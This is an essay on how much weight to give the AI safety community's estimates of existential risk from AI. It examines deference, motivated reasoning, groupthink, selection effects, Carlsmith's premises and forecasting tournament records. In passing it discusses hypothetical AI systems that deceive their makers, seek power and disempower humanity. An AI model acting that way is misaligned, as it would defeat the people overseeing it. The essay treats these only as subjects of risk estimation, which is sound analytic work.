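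Garfinkel's case relied on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with modest computing power finding a key insight and creating an AI that rapidly transforms the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computation and data. Garfinkel also thought that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the risk from AI at around 50%, based on arguments that still had serious gaps.

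Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked. He later conceded that he had done little to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's long experience, which left his main claim under-supported. He still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also denied that being first to take an idea seriously makes someone the best judge of it. A pioneer may be attached to his theory, and may have been early because he was too confident before the evidence came in.

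By contrast, Karnofsky was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk before he changed his mind, and he later analysed why. Garfinkel treats this as a point in favour of Karnofsky's judgement. It also roughly meets Goldman's standard for a second opinion, because although Karnofsky heard the arguments from other people, he had shown that he could reject them.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Garfinkel's post. He thought that Yudkowsky had identified important ideas long before almost anyone else, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for work of that kind. He argued that most people who seem to have better records never made any big claims. In his view, if readers punish bold predictions, they end up deferring to cautious people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers lose their influence. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident,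 but he wanted readers to correct for that and then give Yudkowsky's general worldview considerable weight.

He added that exact probabilities rarely change decisions. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered with the example of work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity, which protects the long-term future only if AI doesn't destroy it first. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, the work loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, which is roughly what Shah took Yudkowsky to believe, it loses all but one ten-thousandth. A funder would have to treat the two cases very differently.

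Richard Ngo is probably right that readers should look to Yudkowsky for ideas worth investigating. But Garfinkel's evidence matters to readers who want an accurate estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Deferring to others can still be reasonable. Garfinkel says that if he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he wouldn't spend them trying to learn the chemistry, and he wouldn't want to ignore people who had already studied the question. A newcomer to AI is in much the same position, and an independent view formed in an afternoon would probably be worse than a borrowed one.

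*Ingroup Deference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a test for when to trust a group's unusual beliefs. If research led its members from ordinary views to the unusual one, an observer who knows this has reason to move towards their view, but if they held it from the start, she has reason to move away from it. The essay suggests giving effective altruists' opinions on existential risk from AI only slightly more weight than other people's, because many members were worried before anyone had done much research, and because people who found the worry plausible stayed while those who found it crazy left.

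The essay also criticises the common argument that sceptics can be ignored because they haven't studied the subject. Mark Zuckerberg knows that Yudkowsky has thought about AI risk for decades, and he still isn't persuaded, so his doubt is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments for Sikhism better than anyone, but most people don't convert on learning this. The comparison is useful, but a sceptic's doubt is weak evidence if he never asked why the experts disagree with him.

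### People who resemble one another

Forecasters can make the same mistakes without copying anyone. *Doing EA Better* (2023), an anonymous essay by about ten effective altruists, says the movement is too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. It describes a typical member as a white man in his twenties or thirties who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university and spent time on LessWrong as a teenager. It also accuses the movement of trusting its leaders too much and confusing seniority with expertise. Citing research on collective intelligence, it argues that groups reason better when their members differ and feel able to speak up.

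If this description is accurate, members' errors should be highly correlated even when each person thinks for herself. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, recommended training procedures that give experts relatively independent opinions. A field whose members read the same forum does roughly the opposite. Demographic variety doesn't guarantee independence, since people from ten countries can all learn about AI from one report.

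Supporters of the movement disputed the claim that it resists deep criticism. A commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from *Doing EA Better*, said he rejected some left-wing critics because their arguments were bad, not because they were outsiders. Another reader asked for one good critique that effective altruists had failed to consider properly. The essay does mention a 2022 contest entry that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried but won no prize.

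The essay's contributors say they each reached most of the criticisms separately before discussing them with one another. That would make their agreement more impressive, but because they are anonymous, nobody else can check the claim. They also belong to the movement they describe as homogeneous, and most of them work on existential risk, so by their own reasoning they count as fewer than ten independent opinions.

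### Narrow ranges and weak support

Widespread deference makes a group's estimates look more certain than they are. Suppose five people start from one report's figure of 15%, adjust it using their own judgment, and arrive at estimates between 10% and 20%. That range shows only how far they were willing to depart from the report. If the report is badly wrong, the true risk could be well outside the range.

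The community's published estimates seem too varied to have simply been copied from one leader or from each other. Yudkowsky's is close to 100%, Scott Alexander's was 33%, Beckstead's works out at about 6% by 2070, and Garfinkel's was in the low to middle single digits, though these figures cover different periods and outcomes. The estimates could still all be too high, or all too low, if everyone relies on the same mistaken assumption about how AI systems develop goals.

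People who defer to a source repeat its error, whether its estimate was too high or too low. Finding that ten opinions are worth only 1.6 independent ones is therefore a reason to rely on them less, but not evidence that they are too high.

Suppose ten forecasters average 20%, and the reader gives her own fallback estimate of 5% the weight of one independent opinion. The weighted average is about 19% if she counts the forecasters as ten independent opinions, and about 14% if she counts them as 1.6. With a fallback of 40%, the same change raises the average from about 22% to about 28%.

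### How to trace an estimate

An estimate is easiest to trace when the person giving it explains where it came from. Clarke suggests that people say, for example, that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Beckstead named Carlsmith and the Open Philanthropy reports as sources, so a reader who has already counted those should give his estimate only a little extra weight.

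If a forecaster doesn't name a source, shared definitions and dates can reveal one, because people who borrow a number often borrow those too. The Future Fund asked about AGI by 2070, and Carlsmith had already estimated the risk up to 2070. The year is arbitrary, so its use in both suggests a connection.

Changes in estimates over time also help show whether opinions are independent. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. If someone else's date moved by the same amount a month later, that person may have followed her, or both may have reacted to the same new AI systems. Asking what changed that person's mind would help show which.

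A person who has assessed an argument herself can usually name its weakest step and say what would change her estimate. It is stronger evidence of independence if she wrote her estimate down before hearing anyone else's, or has rejected some of her source's other conclusions. If she can only say that smart people are worried, it makes more sense to find out who they are and count their opinions instead of hers.

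## Look for motive and group pressure, and for the direction of the error

Motive and group pressure push people towards a particular answer, so they might show which way to correct AI risk estimates. Counting the independent opinions behind the estimates doesn't show this. If people in the community want the risk to be high, or suffer for saying it is low, then their estimates are probably too high. That would give critics the support for premise 5 that Cowen's example didn't provide.

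### Zhang's test for motivated reasoning

In 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the effective altruist organisation Rethink Priorities, argued that the movement should expect to find motivated reasoning in its work. He quoted a consultant who had written a cost-effectiveness analysis for a start-up with a new medical device. The company paid the consultant well and never pressed him for a particular result. He sincerely believed he was being objective, but when he reread the paper about a decade later, he saw that he had slightly favoured the device in almost every choice. Peer reviewers hadn't noticed, because each estimate looked reasonable by itself.

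The same thing could happen in an AI risk estimate. Joe Carlsmith, whose analysis Beckstead relied on, split the danger into six premises in 2021 and multiplied his probabilities for them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Raising each of the first five numbers by a tenth would have given him 8%, and lowering each by a tenth would have given him 3%. Few readers would object to a change of that size, such as 44% instead of 40%.

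Zhang named three conditions that make motivated reasoning more likely: strong ideological reasons to favour an answer before looking into it, little feedback and little reward for being right, and an insular group that rarely hears from respected outsiders who disagree. He thought effective altruism met all three, though he admitted leaving out points in its favour, such as its habit of open and vigorous debate.

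Mistakes alone don't show motivated reasoning, since careless people make them too. But careless mistakes should be about as likely to lower a result as to raise it. Zhang therefore predicted that when an organisation's reasoning is motivated, critics will find errors that mostly favour the conclusion it wants, and careful reanalysis will usually lower its claimed impact.

His examples fit this pattern. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had counted people whose plans it had changed, but when Ajeya Cotra questioned some of them more closely, several said it had played a much smaller role. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had assumed that 5% of its members would drop out each year, which proved optimistic. An outside reviewer reanalysed the work of ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, and found it noticeably less cost-effective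 than the group had claimed. The reviewer added that ALLFED wasn't "uniquely terrible" but "uniquely transparent".

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Suppose an evaluator studies ten charities that each save 100 lives for the same money, and her honest estimates are typically off by 20 lives. On average, the best-looking charity will appear to save about 131 lives. If she publishes only that result, anyone who checks it will probably revise it downwards, even though she was only trying to find the truth. Effective altruists search for the most impressive opportunities, so they should expect many such disappointments. They also chose AI from a list of possible dangers partly because it looked worst, so their estimates of AI risk may be too high for the same reason.

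Zhang claimed less for his examples than some readers did. When a commenter pointed out that he had picked them selectively, he agreed. He thought they were "strong evidence of nonzero motivated reasoning" and indicated some chance that the problem was common, but did not support any stronger claim. He wrote that someone should find out more by going through a representative sample of the movement's arguments and recording which way the errors lean.

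### Which way the AI estimates moved

Nobody seems to have done that for AI risk, but Carlsmith's report comes close to a test case because so many people checked it. Open Philanthropy, his employer, asked for reviews, and twelve reviewers gave overall figures. These ranged from about one in five million (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Seven reviewers came out below Carlsmith's 5% and five above it, with a median of about 3%. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in twelve tosses about 39% of the time, so this split is almost no evidence about whether his estimate leans high or low.

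A second check used reviewers further removed from these circles. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Their combined estimate in May 2023 was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's, which is the result to expect under Zhang's test if motive had inflated the original. The pattern is more complicated for the individual premises.

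| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and has powerful abilities by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| They end up disempowering humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

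If Carlsmith had shaded every step like the consultant, the superforecasters should have lowered most of his numbers. They raised the three about technology and incentives and lowered the three about what happens once AI systems start to misbehave. Motive could still have inflated those last three, which have the least evidence behind them. But the gap may equally reflect an honest disagreement about how well people would respond to an emergency. Carlsmith regards the final premise as largely a question of ethics, so a forecasting record is weak evidence of who is right about it.

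He has said that the superforecasters' written arguments didn't persuade him much, and that he became only somewhat more sceptical of his own view. A critic could call that stubbornness. But he conceded that to be consistent he had to become at least a little less worried after seeing their lower figures, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

Some reviewers thought the report erred in the other direction. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland complained that the report focuses on how humanity might suffer a catastrophe instead of how humanity might reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. He thought this framing could push Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards estimates that are too low. Soares had a related worry that if survival requires several things to go right, multiplying the probabilities of several things going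 wrong can make disaster look too improbable.

Forecasters have also revised their estimates, in both directions. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his from 5% to more than 10%, and Cotra brought forward her date for transformative AI. But the AI 2027 team has moved its dates later. Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* quotes the team as saying that its timelines were longer than 2027 at publication and have become "a bit longer still", and treats this as proof that no evidence can refute them. The charge has some force if the team never says what would make it give up the underlying view. Still, a forecaster motivated to raise alarm would avoid publicly revising a forecast to be less alarming.

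Revising one's own estimate is a poor substitute for outside review, since the same motive can influence both versions. Carlsmith argued in 2023 that people may underrate a danger while it still feels abstract. If they can predict that they will be more frightened once they see powerful AI up close, he thinks they should be more frightened already. Honest estimates could plausibly start too low for this reason, but the argument is also convenient for someone who has just raised their estimate.

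Together, the reviews give Zhang's hypothesis modest support. The least involved reviewers gave a clearly lower figure, while the people Open Philanthropy first approached split almost evenly. But one report is a small sample, and Carlsmith's original figure was well below many others in the community, so it may have been less inflated.

### Groupthink

Pressure from colleagues can distort an estimate even if nobody has a personal stake in it. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in 1972 to explain fiascos such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy's advisers let a weak plan through although some privately doubted it.

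Janis thought groupthink required a close-knit group and was more likely when the group was cut off from outsiders, had members with similar backgrounds, had a leader who pushed a preferred answer, or lacked a regular procedure for weighing alternatives. He thought stress increased the risk, especially when members saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. The symptoms he listed included self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, and an illusion that everyone agreed.

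Later research supports some of this. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts when their leaders announced a preference early, but close-knit teams did no worse than teams of strangers. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historical decisions in 1992 and found that groupthink was linked to faulty procedures but not to closeness or stress. Experiments by Marlene Turner and colleagues that year did find worse decisions in groups that were both close-knit and under threat. Robert Baron reviewed the evidence in 2005 and concluded that the symptoms of groupthink appear in far more groups than Janis supposed, including groups that meet few of his conditions.

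The fact that AI safety researchers share houses and fear the end of the world is therefore weak evidence of groupthink. It matters more whether their leaders announce conclusions before others have formed a view, and whether anyone has the job of looking for alternatives. Yudkowsky's essay on dying with dignity is the sort of announcement that leaders should avoid, judging by Flowers's results. But a community under an illusion of unanimity is unlikely to have published a set of reviews whose risk estimates ranged from one in five million to more than 77%.

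### Prizes for changing the estimates

Janis recommended that leaders invite outside experts and ask members to attack the favoured plan. The Future Fund attempted something similar in 2022 when it offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved its 15% conditional estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. Beckstead promised $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

These thresholds made winning slightly easier for sceptics. A 15% probability corresponds to odds of about 1 to 6. A sceptic had to divide those odds by 2.3 to reach 7%, while someone arguing for a higher risk had to multiply them by 3 to reach 35%. For the larger prize, the factors were 5.7 and 17 respectively. A fund that only wanted to confirm its existing worry would have had no good reason to set those terms.

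The offer lapsed when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy (2023) called its contest a "spiritual successor" and hoped that the much smaller prizes would encourage people who had started entries for the earlier contest to publish them. The new contest received 135 submissions, according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had collected views from outside the community.

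The six winning entries listed in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) all leaned towards less alarm. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that long-term interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, since either would give people less reason to save. Quintin Pope disputed an argument that uses human evolution to predict a sudden break between an AI system's abilities and its values. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that training produces a system that deliberately deceives its makers.

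This counts against the claim that the community ignores deep disagreement about AI, but it is weaker evidence that the disagreement changed anything. Jason Schukraft told a reader that the contest had looked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views, so sceptical winners were no surprise, and that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges "a ton". Perhaps the judges had already considered the arguments, but an outsider couldn't tell that apart from judges admiring an objection without letting it affect their views.

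The prizes also averaged only about $1,700 per submission, a small incentive compared with a career in a field where one funder pays a large share of the salaries. A young researcher probably cares more about what happens to critics who don't win.

### Charges of pressure

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Carla Zoe Cremer recalls that by 2021 she and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense". In December 2021 they published "Democratising Risk", which accused the field of relying on a narrow "techno-utopian" outlook and of giving a few people too much say over humanity's future. They said they had revised the paper 28 times, shown it to more than 20 reviewers, and lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

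Senior scholars had told them privately that they could lose funding for criticising central figures, and some had tried to stop publication. In their experience, the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. Other effective altruists thanked them in private and asked not to be named.

Funders responded quickly. Will MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to pay for critical work. Grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and EA Funds said that such papers wouldn't count against anyone. Cremer and Kemp had written that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. But even unjustified fears can keep people quiet, and a funder's public promise won't reassure people who don't believe it.

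Some of the hostility may have had better grounds. Commenters complained that the paper attempted too much, asserted points it should have argued, and misrepresented the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had discussed mass surveillance as a response to a hypothetical situation and described its dangers. Others pointed out that an early draft had a third author who was on bad terms with many effective altruists. Cremer replied that the reviewers she had described didn't know about that draft. Readers can't judge the reviewers' motives without seeing what they said, but trying to prevent publication is a strange response to a paper that is only weak.

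*EA is very open to some kinds of critique* generalises from this case. It contends that grantmakers rarely fund deep criticism and that some people have faced soft censorship from their superiors. When a sceptical reader asked for more examples of suppressed work, the contributors replied that there are few because fear of the consequences stops people from writing it. That may be true, but the complaint is hard to test if a lack of examples is consistent with it. Anonymous surveys could help by showing whether people report lower AI risk estimates when they can't be identified.

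"Democratising Risk" was mainly about methods and values. Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" had come closer to criticising the estimates. She argued that pressures unrelated to evidence push people towards expecting advanced AI soon, and that secrecy about the supposed reasons protects those expectations from criticism. She mentioned a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected advanced AI within ten years.

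Scott Alexander objected to Jessica Taylor's use of the word "scam" for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Another commenter said that researchers who had lived through "AI winters", when funding dried up after inflated promises, feared that more hype would ruin the field's reputation, and that many of the most eminent said publicly that human-level AI was far away.

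The dispute over secrecy was more productive. One participant compared AI with nuclear weapons, where even a scientist's opinion about what was feasible could have helped a rival. Another suggested that forecasters could at least publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they were withholding, so that readers could discount the hidden part.

Taylor's scepticism about timelines has held up poorly. In 2025 a commenter who had warned in 2019 of a coming backlash against hype returned to the discussion to say that the "boosters" had been "directionally correct" about how much AI would matter. The boosters may well have had the motives Taylor described, but biased people can still be closer to the truth than cautious ones. The commenter was conceding AI's economic and practical importance, which leaves open whether it will cause a catastrophe.

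Critics are still waiting for events to turn out in their favor. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, predicts a financial crash far larger than FTX's and expresses hope that it will lead to similar soul-searching. Such a crash would embarrass people who expected quick profits, but it would be poor evidence about extinction risk, just as the dot-com crash of 2000 was poor evidence about the importance of the internet.

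In Pierson and Gibert's interview *David Thorstad*, Thorstad says effective altruists turned to the distant future partly because of arguments and partly because the idea came to them through transhumanism, a movement that hopes to transform humanity with technology. He also points to incentives, since philanthropic money and media attention have arrived on a scale that universities can hardly match. On his blog, he has criticised the community for publishing influential arguments on forums instead of submitting them to peer review.

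Thorstad doesn't claim that this history refutes anyone's arguments. The history doesn't clearly explain the alarm about AI either, because many transhumanists, including Yudkowsky, began as AI enthusiasts. The early members were committed to the idea that AI would be enormously important, and several came to think it was dangerous even though they had hoped it would not be.

Thorstad also suspects a drift towards dangers that are hard to scrutinise. Ben Garfinkel similarly observes that the community worries most about the risks it can analyse least, but he doesn't think this requires any bias. Suppose five possible dangers each start with a 10% chance of being real, and research then settles four of them. There is a 66% chance that all four prove harmless, in which case the fifth will top the list only because nobody could settle it. People who still put it at 10% would be reasoning correctly,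 even though better evidence would probably show that it was harmless too.

### Motives in both directions

Someone who works on AI safety has several reasons to want to believe the risk is high. Her salary depends on donors who believe it, her friends may believe it, and a high risk makes her work more important than almost anything else she could be doing. Organisations have such reasons too. One commenter on Taylor's essay pointed out that a technology with great promise and great danger is an excellent advertisement for think tanks and universities, because everyone will need their advice. AI companies can also benefit, because describing a product as powerful enough to end the world can make it more attractive to buyers.

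Motives to underestimate the risk are at least as strong as motives to exaggerate it. An engineer at an AI company may own shares that would lose much of their value if governments restricted its products. She would also rather not believe she is helping to build something that could kill her children. People who hope AI will cure their own or a relative's disease have reason to dismiss arguments for delay. For years, researchers who took extinction seriously risked looking foolish to most academics.

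Many people in the community have motives both to overstate the risk and to understate it. A safety researcher at an AI company may want to believe that the danger is serious, because that justifies her job, but also that it is small enough for her company to be right to build AI. It is hard to say which way these motives would bias her overall, so a critic who lists only the motives for alarm has not shown that the estimates are too high.

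Statements against a person's interest are more informative. Suppose safety researchers would call the risk serious 80% of the time if it is and 50% of the time if it isn't. Hearing one say so multiplies the odds that it is serious by 1.6. If engineers with valuable shares would say so 40% of the time when it is serious and 10% when it isn't, hearing one say so multiplies the odds by 4. Garfinkel's review of Carlsmith's report put the risk by 2070 at only 0.4%, and by the same reasoning it deserves extra weight, because he made his career in AI governance.

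### Who enters the field

A field's estimates can be too high even if none of its members reasons badly. Zhang gave the example of cryptocurrency start-ups whose business plans only made sense if bitcoin rose at least fivefold in value. Even if everyone had formed an honest opinion of bitcoin, the people who joined those companies would nearly all be optimists.

Suppose 1,000 people each make a fair attempt to estimate AI risk. Their middle answer is 5%, and because the question is hard, about one in six says 14% or more. If only those people take jobs in AI safety, the middle estimate within the field will be about 20% (assuming the original 1,000 estimates follow a bell curve when expressed as odds on a logarithmic scale). An outsider who surveys the field will get a figure about four times as high as if she had surveyed all 1,000.

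Selection continues after people are hired. Those who become less worried have less reason to stay, and those who stay write most of the articles. Zhang pointed out that readers hear mainly from true believers and a few "curmudgeons" with biases of their own. Professional critics are also a selected group, and Thorstad's estimate of one in five million may be as unrepresentative as Soares's 77%.

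Selection is the best reason so far to think that the community's estimates lean towards alarm. It requires no misconduct, so it would have been just as good a reason if FTX had been an honest company. The right size for the correction depends on why people joined. A reader should go most of the way back to 5% if members joined because they had made larger errors than everyone else, but stay closer to 20% if they had read more of the evidence and found it convincing.

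She can't avoid the problem by asking only the people who build AI systems. Some of those who feared the technology most will have refused to build it, so the risk estimates she gets may be too low.

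## Check the estimates against forecasting records and outsiders' views

Scandals, motives and group pressure are indirect evidence of how well people forecast. A record of past forecasts is more direct, and where one exists it should usually outweigh them. Suppose the patient with stomach pain learns from the hospital's figures that, of the last 200 people his doctor diagnosed with appendicitis after a night without sleep, 170 had it. He should put his own chance near 85% and stop worrying about her tiredness, because the figure already reflects its effect. If someone had scored 200 of the community's forecasts of AI catastrophes, a reader could stop worrying about FTX for the same reason.

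Nobody has a forecasting record for human extinction, and waiting won't produce a useful one. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3% gives survival a 97% chance, and one who puts it at 0.38% gives survival a 99.62% chance. Survival is therefore only about 1.03 times as probable under the second estimate as under the first. Researchers can score shorter-term forecasts, such as how well AI systems will do on an exam in two years. Those scores show how well forecasters understand the pace of the technology, which is only one part of an AI risk estimate.

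### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, collected short-range and long-range forecasts in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading one another. No one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

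Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

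Months of argument hardly moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The paper suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing correction. The strong proponents also overestimated how worried other people were.

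This is fairly direct evidence of the bias that critics allege, but it also has an innocent explanation. Someone can expect ordinary progress until 2030 and a disaster in 2070 because the disaster depends on systems that don't exist yet. The sceptics' long-range forecasts couldn't be checked against events either.

The experts were only partly independent of the community. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report, in which about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruist meetup. If everyone answered the question, about 34 experts and 8 superforecasters had attended one, or a quarter of all participants. Attending one meetup is a weak tie, and the 42% covers experts on every subject, not just AI. Still, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is clearly more independent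 than the experts' estimate.

Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who knew more about probability or already had a view, but offered no test of this.

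Scott Alexander, whose estimate of 33% was far above both groups', asked on Astral Codex Ten whether he had to defer to them. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He went no further partly because Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, reported that he hadn't noticed anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also said that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype.

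### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
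| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Rapid progress in language models raised all four scores in the table, so the results aren't independent. Together they probably provide little more evidence than a single result that was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, that ratio would be about 65.

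Experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. Different people answered the climate and AI questions, but both groups of experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

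Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that current trends will continue. Neither rule can give a probability of extinction by AI, since there is no trend to extend.

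Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. This is a problem both for critics who think only poor forecasters worry about AI and for anyone who trusts the 0.38% estimate because superforecasters produced it. But it is only weak evidence that no link exists, because few of the 38 questions concerned AI and luck affects anyone's score on so few questions. The most and least worried participants had also largely agreed about the near future, so their scores on those forecasts could not differ much.

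The superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but this explains little of why their extinction estimates were lower. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI would be built by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI arrives. The next large batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

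### Forecasts from inside the community

The institute's tournament compared experts with superforecasters, so it didn't test the community directly. A survey by the website AI Digest comes closer to doing so. It asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses their answers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

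| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
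| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on the whole, and most of the errors underestimated progress. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because the test was flawed. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found faulty checks in at least 59% of the 138 problems that models most often failed. If correct answers can't pass those checks, a model can't honestly score above about 84%.

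Ajeya Cotra, whose views on AI timelines many people followed in 2022, came third out of the 421. One year's ranking partly reflects luck, but this kind of evidence should count for more than her links to organisations that trusted Bankman-Fried.

Cotra's influential report did less well. In a review quoted by a LessWrong commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander wrote that she had been roughly right about spending and the price of computation, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the true figure was closer to 200%. Her dates for advanced AI therefore came out too late. People who deferred to her in 2022 all adopted this error, which made them too complacent about timing.

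AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, instead overestimated the speed of AI progress. It describes AI systems automating coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the forecasters' assessment of their own work, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted.

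They had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project explains that they made that estimate before the research group METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, and the leading companies were closer together than predicted.

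In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to 70–90%. Progress may have sped up, but the two grades aren't comparable because the later one leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly. The update also reports that China had not pooled its AI projects, although the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. Forecasters who grade themselves choose what to count, and that choice affects the result here. The February figure would have been 75% or more if they had averaged individual predictions instead of categories. They published the spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the calculation.

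The AI Futures Project has since said that its dates are based on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. That is sensible to forecast, but the dates are harder to score because anyone can blame a missed one on regulation or caution.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027 has a mixed record too. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum scorecard named after it, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates two others as too early to judge and leaves another two open.

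Two groups of forecasters seem to have overestimated public concern about AI. The 421 forecasters expected more than three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem as actually did. The AI Futures Project calls public salience its biggest predictive error, though it suspects it picked a poor measure, because AI does seem more prominent than a year ago. If the error is real, these forecasters understand AI better than they understand how the public reacts to it. That matters for estimates of extinction risk, because the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him mainly about what happens once AI systems start to misbehave. But forecasters who expect too much public alarm would, if anything, be too hopeful that people will step in.

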